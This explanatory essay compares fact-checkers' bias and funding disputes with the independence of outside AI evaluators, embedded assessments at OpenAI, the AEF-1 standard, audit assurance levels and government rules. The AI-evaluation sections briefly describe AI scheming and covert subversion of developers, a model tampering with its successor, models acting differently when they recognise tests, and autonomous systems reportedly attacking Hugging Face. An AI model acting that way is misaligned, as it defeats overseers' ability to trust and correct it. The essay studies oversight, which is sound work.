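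The same researchers reported almost complete agreement on whether statements were true or false. Much of this agreement was automatic, because the Post's database contains only statements it considered false or misleading. The 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True are a better test, and only one of them appeared in the database. Of 100 randomly sampled claims that PolitiFact had checked, Snopes had also checked eight and FactCheck.org 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether a claim was true.

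The largest comparison is by Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. They used software to match 22,349 articles that Snopes and PolitiFact published between 2016 and August 2022. They found 749 Snopes claims with a match at PolitiFact. The two organizations gave the same rating to 521 of them, or 69.6 percent. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs and sorted them by the reason for the difference:

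| Reason | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes used a label PolitiFact lacks, such as "Miscaptioned" | 98 |
| They focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes checked before the evidence was in | 13 |
| They contradicted each other | 1 |

The one contradiction was about a column in which Ben Carson, a Republican politician, wrote that anyone caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and be deported. A later claim was that Carson had meant illegal immigrants. Snopes agreed and rated the claim Mostly True, but PolitiFact thought "anyone" could include any American and rated it Mostly False.

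"One contradiction in 749" makes fact-checkers sound more consistent than they are. The 57 pairs of different claims should not count either way, and without them Snopes and PolitiFact gave the same rating 75 percent of the time. The 59 differences of focus matter to readers. For example, Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21 percent pay raise False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because the members' office budgets had gone up. The verdicts are also not fully independent, because the organizations read each other's work. PolitiFact cited Snopes when it checked a rumor about the rapper DMX and a COVID-19 vaccine.

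Fact-checkers seem to do worse on broad political disputes. In *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics*, Marietta, Barker and Bowser compared how PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Post's column treated climate change, racism and the national debt. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the three agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the debt, and only PolitiFact assessed the influence of racism. This result probably differs from the one for Snopes and PolitiFact largely because whether the debt is dangerous is a very different question from whether a video is real.

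The agreement studies give good reason to trust a fact-checker who rates a claim plainly false, but much less reason to trust the choice between Half True and Mostly False. A biased fact-checker would have the most freedom to favor a party when making that choice, but the studies don't show whether any did.

### Two standards of proof

Morgan Marietta, the political scientist who led the comparison of the three fact-checkers, told Pacific Standard how bias could enter without any false statement. The magazine gives the example of two children, Dick and Jane, who each take half the cookies from a jar. When their mother asks who did it, each truthfully says that the other took cookies. A fact-checker could ask a friendly question about Dick, whether there is reason to believe him, and a hostile one about Jane, whether her answer is misleading. The answer to both is yes, so the fact-checker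 can defend both verdicts even though the children behaved identically. Marietta thinks fact-checkers switch between these questions depending on which claims strike them as suspicious.

In 2022 Kat Cammack, a Republican member of Congress, said the Biden administration was sending baby formula to migrants at the border during a shortage, and criticized its priorities. Glenn Kessler of the Post gave the claim four Pinocchios. The administration was sending formula, but the law required it to. In the polemical essay *Fact-Checking the Fact-Checkers*, Gurwinder accuses Kessler of condemning an accurate statement over a small implication. But Gurwinder admits that Kessler was also hard on the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, who said that millions of Americans worked two or three jobs. About eight million did, but Kessler still called the statement misleading. These cases suggest that Kessler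 was uncharitable to both sides rather than partisan.

PolitiFact's treatment of Obama's promise that Americans could keep their health insurance is a stronger example. IVN's *How Reliable Are Fact Check Sources* recounts that PolitiFact rated the promise Half True in 2012. At the end of 2013, PolitiFact named it the Lie of the Year. PolitiFact had good reason to give a harsher rating before Obama's reelection, even though insurers had not yet sent out the millions of cancellation notices it could cite to defend the change. Its 2012 article had already explained that people could not simply keep their plans "through thick and thin."

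Even twenty examples of apparent bias cannot establish a pattern, because critics choose which examples to cite, just as fact-checkers choose which claims to check. In a proper test, fact-checkers would rate matched statements from different parties without knowing which party each came from.

*When Fact Checkers Stop Checking Facts* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues more broadly that fact-checkers rule on opinions and then cite experts as though that settled the matter. PolitiFact rated Trump's claim to have "stopped six wars" Mostly False, though nobody can know what would have happened without him. The complaint is fair about the word "stopped," but a fact-checker can still find out whether there were six wars and whether the fighting ended. Readers would learn less if fact-checkers avoided every claim with an uncertain part. *Anatomy of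 a Fact Check* (2017), Lucas Graves's study of fact-checkers at work, defends them on similar grounds. Graves sees their daily routines as a practical way to establish facts even when the debate around those facts involves values.

### Do fact-checkers share one outlook?

Gurwinder writes that fact-checkers "presumably" share the liberal beliefs of the organizations that fund them. This is a guess based on their funding, without data about the staff, but it is plausible in the United States, where surveys of journalists find many more Democrats than Republicans. If it is right, Uscinski's objection is serious, because fact-checkers who all lean the same way could agree with one another and still be wrong.

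Comparing fact-checkers' judgments with those of people who don't share their political leaning is a better test of bias than asking how they vote. A 2021 study by Jennifer Allen and colleagues found that small, politically balanced groups of laypeople did about as well as three professional fact-checkers at rating 207 articles. If liberal bias had driven the professionals' ratings, the balanced groups should have come to different conclusions. The fact-checkers were unanimous on only 49.3 percent of the articles. The Patriot Post cites this as proof that fact-checking is subjective, but it also reports the study's main finding, that the lay groups did about as well.

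*Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compared the verdicts of Community Notes contributors with professional fact-checks that other users had linked to in replies. The two agreed on 80.2 percent of the tweets that had both, but few tweets did, and those may have been unusually clear cases. PolitiFact's ratings also have some indirect support. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* found that people who followed public figures with worse PolitiFact ratings shared news from worse sources, and politically balanced groups of laypeople agreed that those sources were worse.

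This is fairly strong evidence that politics does not decide most verdicts. It is weaker evidence about how fact-checkers choose which claims to check, where a shared outlook could do more damage. If nobody in a newsroom finds a popular liberal claim suspicious, nobody will check it, and there will be no verdict to compare with anyone else's.

Fact-checkers have failed to persuade most Republicans that they are fair. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70 percent of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favor one side, compared with 29 percent of Democrats. This is evidence of fact-checkers' reputation rather than of bias, since Republicans could hold this view either because fact-checkers treat their party unfairly or because fact-checkers are fair and the party gets more bad ratings. In either case, fact-checkers cannot correct people who have stopped listening to them.

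PolitiFact tried to win some of them back. In the fall of 2017 it sent staff to Oklahoma, Alabama and West Virginia to meet readers and check local claims. The following February it hired two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, as "reader advocates." Readers pointed out that the Democrat, Alan Grayson, had had a physical altercation with a reporter in 2016, and PolitiFact dismissed him within hours. Gateway Journalism Review called the episode a failure of PolitiFact's own "basic fact-finding mission."

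### The Weekly Standard and ThinkProgress

In December 2017, Facebook tried to make its program more balanced by admitting *The Weekly Standard*, a conservative magazine whose fact-checking section was weeks old. The magazine was the first partner with an open political position. Left-leaning groups protested at once. Angelo Carusone, who led the liberal watchdog Media Matters, pointed out that the magazine called itself a magazine of opinion.

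In September 2018 the liberal site ThinkProgress published an article with a headline claiming that Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh had "said" he would kill *Roe v. Wade*, the decision that protected abortion rights. Kavanaugh had not said this; the writer had inferred it by combining his Senate testimony with an earlier speech. *The Weekly Standard* rated the article false, and Facebook reduced its reach and warned people who had shared it. ThinkProgress accused Facebook of letting a conservative magazine censor a liberal site.

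The headline was literally false, and a reader who saw only the headline would have been misinformed. But the article laid out its reasoning, and a fact-checker could have objected to one verb without calling the whole article false. Kavanaugh's 2022 vote to overturn *Roe* makes the article's inference look better, but it doesn't mean that he announced his intention in 2018.

Adding *The Weekly Standard* had not settled the argument about bias. Liberals now complained about a conservative fact-checker in almost the same words conservatives had used about liberal ones. Facebook had balanced its list of partners, but a single partner still decided each case. A verdict that *The Weekly Standard* and a liberal outlet had reached together would have been harder to dismiss. Gurwinder similarly recommends that people with opposing views establish the facts together.

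### From bias to censorship

Before 2016 a politician who disliked a fact-check could ignore it. Facebook's program gave fact-checks consequences, and critics began to watch fact-checkers more closely. In 2018 the political news site RealClearPolitics started a project to review the work of six American fact-checkers. The project's founder, Kalev Leetaru, told Poynter (2018) that it was inspired partly by Silicon Valley's growing reliance on fact-checkers as "third-party arbiters of truth."

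In January 2025, Meta accused fact-checkers of both bias and censorship. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that their biases had shown up in what they chose to check and how, and that a program meant to inform people had too often become "a tool to censor." On Joe Rogan's podcast, Mark Zuckerberg compared the program to George Orwell's *1984*. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* calls the charges unsubstantiated, and Meta's own European figures on reversed penalties were evidence against them.

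Jacobson reported that Angie Drobnic Holan, the IFCN's director, told its 2026 conference, "Fact-checking is not censorship; it is not a partisan cause." Defenders can point out that a fact-check adds information and leaves the original claim for anyone to read. Meta, not its partners, decided how each rating would affect a post. The First Amendment restricts the government, not a company choosing what to recommend to its users.

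The critics' best reply is that most people see only what a platform shows them. A user whose post Meta demotes can still speak but loses most of the audience, perhaps because of a judgment that another fact-checker would not have shared. In November 2021 a fact-checker applied the label "missing context" to a *British Medical Journal* article about problems in a COVID-19 vaccine trial, and Facebook attached a warning to the article. The journal protested that the fact-checker had identified no factual errors. A label like that is a judgment about emphasis, and it's hard to see why a social media company should discourage people from sharing a medical journal article because of it.

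Critics also blame fact-checkers for things platforms did themselves. Gurwinder says fact-checkers caused the suppression of the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. But Facebook itself banned claims that the virus was man-made in February 2021, and lifted the ban three months later. Conservatives also accused the Biden administration of pressing Meta to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. In June 2024 the Supreme Court declined to restrict such contacts because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. If officials did force removals, that would be censorship in the ordinary sense, but by officials rather than fact-checkers.

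Fact-checkers have a harder time answering the charge of censorship than the charge of bias. They can respond to a charge of bias by publishing their sources, correcting an error or checking more statements by the other party. But accuracy doesn't answer someone who objects to platforms acting on fact-checkers' verdicts at all. The IFCN's rules on nonpartisanship don't either, because they govern how a fact-checker reaches a verdict and not what a platform does with it.

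The accusation became government policy in Trump's second term. Brendan Carr, Trump's choice to lead the Federal Communications Commission, had already promised in November 2024 to "dismantle" what he called a "censorship cartel." Trump then signed an executive order on "ending federal censorship," which *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* interprets as aimed at platforms' use of fact-checkers. In December 2025 news organizations reported that the State Department had told consular officers to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers, had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or similar fields. The officers were to try to refuse visas to anyone they found responsible for, or complicit in, censoring protected speech in the United States.

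The administration presented the instruction as a defense of Americans' free speech against foreigners who had helped to restrict it. But the instruction treated fact-checking as grounds for suspicion, even though fact-checkers publish opinions and evidence that the First Amendment would protect if an American published them in the United States. Most of Meta's remaining partners are abroad, so a fact-checker in Nairobi or São Paulo who rated posts under a contract Meta wrote might now have to explain that work to an American consul.

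Nina Jankowicz gave the keynote address at the fact-checkers' 2026 conference. She had briefly led a federal board on disinformation in 2022, until critics who called it censorship forced it to close. In her speech, she condemned the visa denials, congressional investigations, and American lobbying against the European Union's rules for platforms, and told the audience, "We did not do anything wrong." That goes too far, given the weak middle ratings and PolitiFact's handling of Obama's promise. Those are reasons to argue with a fact-checker's work, but they do not justify keeping someone out of the country for doing it.

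## Who gives AI evaluators their standing, and who writes their rules?

Fact-checkers had the approval of journalists, readers and prize juries for years before a platform paid them, while AI evaluators started with the approval of the companies they assess. In early 2023 OpenAI let a small team from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test GPT-4 before its release, and the public first read the results in OpenAI's own report on the model. That team became METR, now one of the best-known evaluators.

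Evaluators still need a company's invitation to test an unreleased model. Since September 2026, the leading companies have also promised to bring evaluators inside. Evaluators have written their own rules for this work, and lawmakers have begun to write some too.

### Invitations from companies and governments

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies what AI models can do on their own and whether their developers could keep them under control. Apollo Research looks for "scheming," which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Transluce, the laboratory that found models responding differently to different users, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute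 (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, works on how outsiders should audit AI companies.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that third-party assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots, and that OpenAI also hopes to foster trust. The Frontier Model Forum says that internal teams do the main risk assessments and that outsiders complement them where appropriate. A company that invites an outside evaluator benefits from the evaluator's good reputation because it can cite the evaluator when it releases a model.

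Governments gave the field a second source of standing. Britain set up its institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023. The United States then set up its own at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2024 OpenAI promised the American institute early access to its next frontier model. The Decoder reported that the promise came after Jan Leike, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company had broken its commitment to use 20 percent of its computing power for safety. Having a government body examine the model was a good way for OpenAI to answer such criticism.

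These institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which also writes guidance on methods, such as *Best Practice* (2026), on automated tests of language models. The institutes have an official status that no nonprofit can match. But their early access to unreleased models has depended on agreements with the companies, a weakness they have shared with METR and Apollo.

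Evaluators have recently begun to attract their own audience. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up developing new models. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment raised concern about how close the top companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. Some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation. Fact-checkers gained influence in a similar way, but METR could not have written its report without Anthropic's cooperation.

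### The September pledges

In the summer of 2026, autonomous AI systems belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

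Apollo also gives more general reasons for evaluators to work inside a company during development. Companies use their models internally long before releasing them, and a misaligned model could do damage in that time, such as by tampering with its successor. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where it runs a model. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so good behavior in a test may not carry over to real use. An evaluator inside the company could look into each of these problems.

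Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it had been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the argument about timing does not depend on who makes it, because an evaluator who first sees a model in June cannot find its problems in March.

Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would have them too, with "employee-like access." Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also made public statements that evaluators took as support. On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which welcomed these calls and set five conditions:

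1. Evaluators should be independent and control what they publish. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
2. Companies should embed several organizations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect certain critical interests, such as security and customers' data.
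4. Companies should not be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

More than 100 people signed the letter at first, and the number later passed 200. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, and people who work for evaluators. All signed in a personal capacity, so the letter does not commit their organizations to refuse a contract that breaks the conditions.

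GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three days later by a British research center, made similar proposals with more detail about the assessments themselves. It recommends starting with three subjects: how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned with their developers' intentions. It also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. OpenAI set out its own version on September 22, with four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for doing so, as Constantin reported. By the end of September, evaluators, academics and a company they would assess had all proposed terms. None of them could impose their terms on the others, but OpenAI had the strongest position because it controlled whether outsiders got access to the company.

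### The first evaluators inside OpenAI

On November 16 OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can bring out this behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults.

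Goodfire's role is different because its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work. That seems right, since a consultant who helps a company debug its models may make them safer, but the public learns little from the work.

Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible evaluators, but thought the program fell short of what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports the second point, describing the access Transluce was given as "not comparable to" an employee's. Its staff can use a handful of models and read selected internal tests and safety documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

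Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

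An employee who thinks a safety test was rigged is unlikely to say so through a channel the employer supervises. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The claim about standards is hard to accept in full, because the forum had published five conditions two months earlier. They weren't an agreed industry standard, but OpenAI could have adopted them.

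The Transluce pilot does well on some of those conditions. OpenAI does not pay Transluce and will give the full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The pilot does worse on publication. The letter allowed redactions for a short list of critical interests, but OpenAI can request the removal of "intellectual property and other non-public information," which covers nearly everything inside an AI company. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, where embedding was supposed to be most useful.

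Transluce chairs the forum that published the letter, and its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed it. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms that fell short of the letter's conditions. This was probably sensible, because the alternative was no access, and Transluce has published the restrictions and hopes for broader access in early 2027. It also shows that such conditions can do little when the company being evaluated can wait for an evaluator willing to accept less.

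### What AEF-1 asks

The forum had already published a more formal document, AEF-1, in December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for calling an AI evaluation independent, covering control of the evaluator, access, editorial freedom, disclosure and conflicts of interest, and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, were among the first to use it.

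The clause on control requires that the "system provider" (the company whose model is under test) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." An evaluator owned by OpenAI could not call its test of GPT-6 independent. The clause on conflicts of interest requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed" potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. More specific questions follow, including whether the company's competitors own shares in the evaluator and whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the company or a direct competitor.

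Access and editorial freedom are harder to judge with a yes or no, as the Transluce pilot illustrates. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document its working conditions in its final report, and has said it will disclose which access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It has editorial control over the text, subject to the two restrictions on publication. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether a conclusion such as "we found no deception" covers everything Transluce wanted to examine or only what OpenAI let it see.

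The fact-checkers' code works differently.

| | IFCN code | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Fact-checkers, through their association | Evaluators, through their association |
| What it covers | An organization, for a year or two | A single evaluation |
| Who completes the assessment | An outside assessor, followed by a board vote | The evaluator |

AEF-1 covers one evaluation at a time, so an evaluator could meet it in March and fail to meet it in June. This suits AI evaluation because each contract has its own terms. Fact-checkers use roughly the same method on every claim, so certifying the organization makes more sense for them.

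The larger difference is that the IFCN can suspend or expel a signatory, while AEF-1 appears to have no such procedure. The forum's letter calls for conditions like those in AEF-1 to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced," which implies that nobody enforces them now. Readers or rival evaluators therefore have to catch any misleading answers an evaluator gives on the checklist.

AEF-1 is at about the stage the IFCN's code had reached before Facebook made it a condition of payment. An AI company, insurer or government could likewise accept only evaluations that meet AEF-1. Someone would then need to verify the checklists.

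### Gaps in the standard

In the post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) questioned the forum members' donors and ties to the industry. Some people involved in the forum responded by citing AEF-1 as evidence of their safeguards. On December 3, 2026, Bak-Coleman published a detailed attack on AEF-1, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), concluding that the standard is full of loopholes.

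The clearest one is in the employment question, which asks whether staff "simultaneously" work for the company or a competitor. Someone who left OpenAI last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman found such cases. An evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR answered no to the question. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. Scientific journals address this by asking about a period of time. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for example, asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

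Bak-Coleman is right about the question but goes too far in suggesting that the standard permits silence. The general clause requires an evaluator to disclose relevant potential conflicts, and a pending job offer from the company under evaluation is plainly one. In the Anthropic case, Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from the disclosures section of METR's own report, so readers could learn of the job talks there. But the general clause lets the evaluator decide what is relevant. A specific question would make it much harder to omit or forget an awkward fact.

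The standard is also weak on competitors. Its control clause covers only the company under test, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaking that clause, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which is now assessing OpenAI and raised money from Anthropic in 2025, although he acknowledges that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The gap would be easy to close. The forum has already closed it for embedded evaluators, by saying in its own letter that frontier AI companies in general should not own or govern them.

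Medical guideline panels offer a stricter model. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a panelist's tie to the maker of a competing drug as relevant, so the panelist may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations concerned. AEF-1 relies mostly on disclosure, which lets readers know about a conflict but doesn't remove it.

Bak-Coleman also objects to how the standard treats relatives and friends, and imagines an evaluator whose sister owns shares in the company under test and whose father's charity pays for the evaluation. During the evaluation, the sister offers the evaluator a job. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this. The general clause would if the evaluator were honest, but conflict-of-interest rules exist partly to deal with dishonest people. A related complaint is that the forum's donors may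 have stakes in AI companies, and the standard does not require anyone to disclose them.

Future access is the hardest problem for any standard to solve. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even without a job offer or shares in the company. Transluce is in this position now, because it expects to do a larger assessment at OpenAI in early 2027 and the two have not finalized the details. That does not mean Transluce will soften its findings, but no checklist can reveal whether it does, because an evaluator may not notice its own leniency. The letter's condition on retaliation mentions lawsuits and funding. It could also have mentioned refusing later access, but a company could easily give another reason for not inviting an evaluator back. Only a rule that stopped companies from choosing their evaluators would remove the incentive.

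### How much confidence an audit can give

A six-week review and a two-year audit can both find that a company's safeguards work, but the two findings do not deserve the same confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how far to rely on a result. Contributors to the paper included staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce.

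| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with limited internal information | Possible already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Internal safety documents, samples of logs, staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and anything else of concern | Not yet feasible |
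| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough to detect active attempts to deceive the auditor | Not yet feasible |

The lower two levels can detect honest mistakes but are less likely to catch a company that is lying. The top level is meant to give "treaty-grade" confirmation, which governments might want if they agreed to limit AI development and needed proof of compliance. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

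They also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about what it examined but wrong about the company. For example, an auditor might find good safeguards on a company's main chatbot, but the company could be running a more capable model internally with broader permissions, or could have loosened a filter the week after the test. The report on the chatbot would be accurate, but it would mislead a reader who took it as a verdict on the company.

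By these definitions, Transluce's pilot is somewhere between the first and second levels. It includes access to internal documents and unreleased models, but only for six weeks and on one subject. Apollo's pilot is closer to the second level, since it runs for four months and includes training data and some conversations with staff. Neither pilot would reliably catch deliberate deception by OpenAI, and neither evaluator has claimed that it would.

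No body yet has the authority to enforce the scale, so an auditor could describe a quick review as "moderate assurance." Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors," a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction, which would address much of Bak-Coleman's complaint about recent jobs. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors also include cooling-off periods.

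The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. This is nearly true of unreleased models, but outsiders also run their own tests on released ones.

### What governments require

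The American government has so far relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a White House accord on AI safety, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The four-point accord includes independent audits. Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, suggests that the accord is not legally binding.

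The White House published the accord's first deadlines in early December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, so a company could keep its promise to hire an auditor even if the audit took years.

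In *Schellman CEO*, a *Fortune* opinion article about a "giant loophole" in the accord, Avani Desai (2026) asked who audits the auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit if the government required accreditation, though the question is still a good one. OpenAI presented its four embedded assessors as a way of keeping its commitments under the accord, but it chose them and negotiated their terms.

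California has gone further than the federal government. Its 2025 law SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer must describe its approach but does not have to hire an evaluator. New York's RAISE Act also makes developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about those who assess AI systems. SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations, which the state selects and regulates, to do these assessments. AB 1405 concerns AI auditors. The version introduced in 2025 would require auditors to enroll with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct to the agency.

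Fact-checkers never had this kind of state recognition, and they had good reason to avoid it, because it would let a government decide who may contradict it. That danger is smaller when assessors are judging a company. But regulating assessors doesn't oblige any company to use one. As introduced, SB 813 let developers decide whether to seek certification and offered those who obtained it some protection in lawsuits over injuries.

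An incentive like that can persuade a company to accept scrutiny, but it also gives the company a reason to look for the most lenient assessor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people." The center also published an overview of the competing plans, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), and has its own stake in the outcome as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. A state regulator that could remove lenient assessors would reduce the danger if it had the staff to identify them.

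The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk," but they may do this themselves. The accompanying code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they are complying with the Act, also requires qualified independent evaluators to test these models. A company can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as a similar one it has already assessed, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one.

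| Rule | Binding? | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Explain the use of third parties |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Evaluation required, but the company may do it |
| EU code of practice | Only on companies that sign | Required, with two exceptions |

The second European exception makes the definition of a qualified evaluator very important. If the standard is high, few organizations will meet it and companies can more easily say that they found nobody, but a low standard lets a company hire a friendly firm with little expertise. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on what qualifications and independence to expect, and the European Commission published a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. If regulators turn these expectations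 into rules, evaluators in Europe will have to meet a definition of independence that they did not write.

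## Who pays AI evaluators, and what do the companies control?

Meta could hurt fact-checkers by ending its payments. An AI evaluator can depend on a company that has never paid it. METR takes no money from AI companies, so none of them can hurt it that way, but it cannot study an unreleased model unless the developer provides the model, the computing to run it and people to answer questions. The developer can also usually strike confidential facts from the report. Some of METR's staff have close friends at the companies.

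### Gifts, grants and contracts

Donations provide most of METR's funding. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED; foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts; individuals from the trading firm Jane Street; and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees. Its list of funders gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether losing one would force METR to cut staff.

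AVERI also takes no cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free credits for running their models. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to accept money from these companies, even for evaluations, as long as it discloses this, but it has not yet done a paid evaluation. It refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control or rule out a line of research. Transluce discloses in the policy that 6 percent of its 2025 revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32 percent from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted gifts. It received nothing from the companies themselves.

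Under a contract, the customer buys a particular piece of work and can decline to buy another. Meta paid fact-checkers this way. The arrangement would be a bigger problem for an AI evaluator that sold assessments, because the evaluator would be judging its own customer, whereas the fact-checkers were judging Meta's users.

Gifts from employees are safer in one respect, because no executive at Anthropic can cancel them. The donors may give because they want outsiders to watch their employer more closely. But if much of their wealth is in company shares, a report that badly damaged Anthropic would leave them with less to give. Transluce also doesn't state how many people gave the 32 percent, and a single donor on that scale would be much harder to replace than one of fifty. The figure covers only people who worked for an AI company when they gave, so it would exclude a gift from someone who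 had left Anthropic a week earlier.

These gifts could also lead a critic to suspect Transluce of being too hard on OpenAI in its current review of the company's tests for deception, since a third of Transluce's revenue came from employees of a rival. Transluce's policy requires it to disclose such funding along with its findings.

A foundation that funds evaluators usually has no product for them to judge. It mostly influences which questions they study. If evaluators all apply to the same few foundations, questions that don't interest those foundations may go unstudied, much as some claims by national politicians went unchecked while Meta was paying fact-checkers to check rumors.

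On money alone, the evaluators are in a better position than the fact-checkers that got most of their income from Meta. Transluce would have lost 38 percent of its revenue if it had lost every gift from employees of the two companies, but dozens of people might have had to change their minds for all those gifts to stop. Among the fact-checkers that reported Meta's share of their 2025 income, more than a third got over half of it from Meta, which could end the payments with one decision.

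### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

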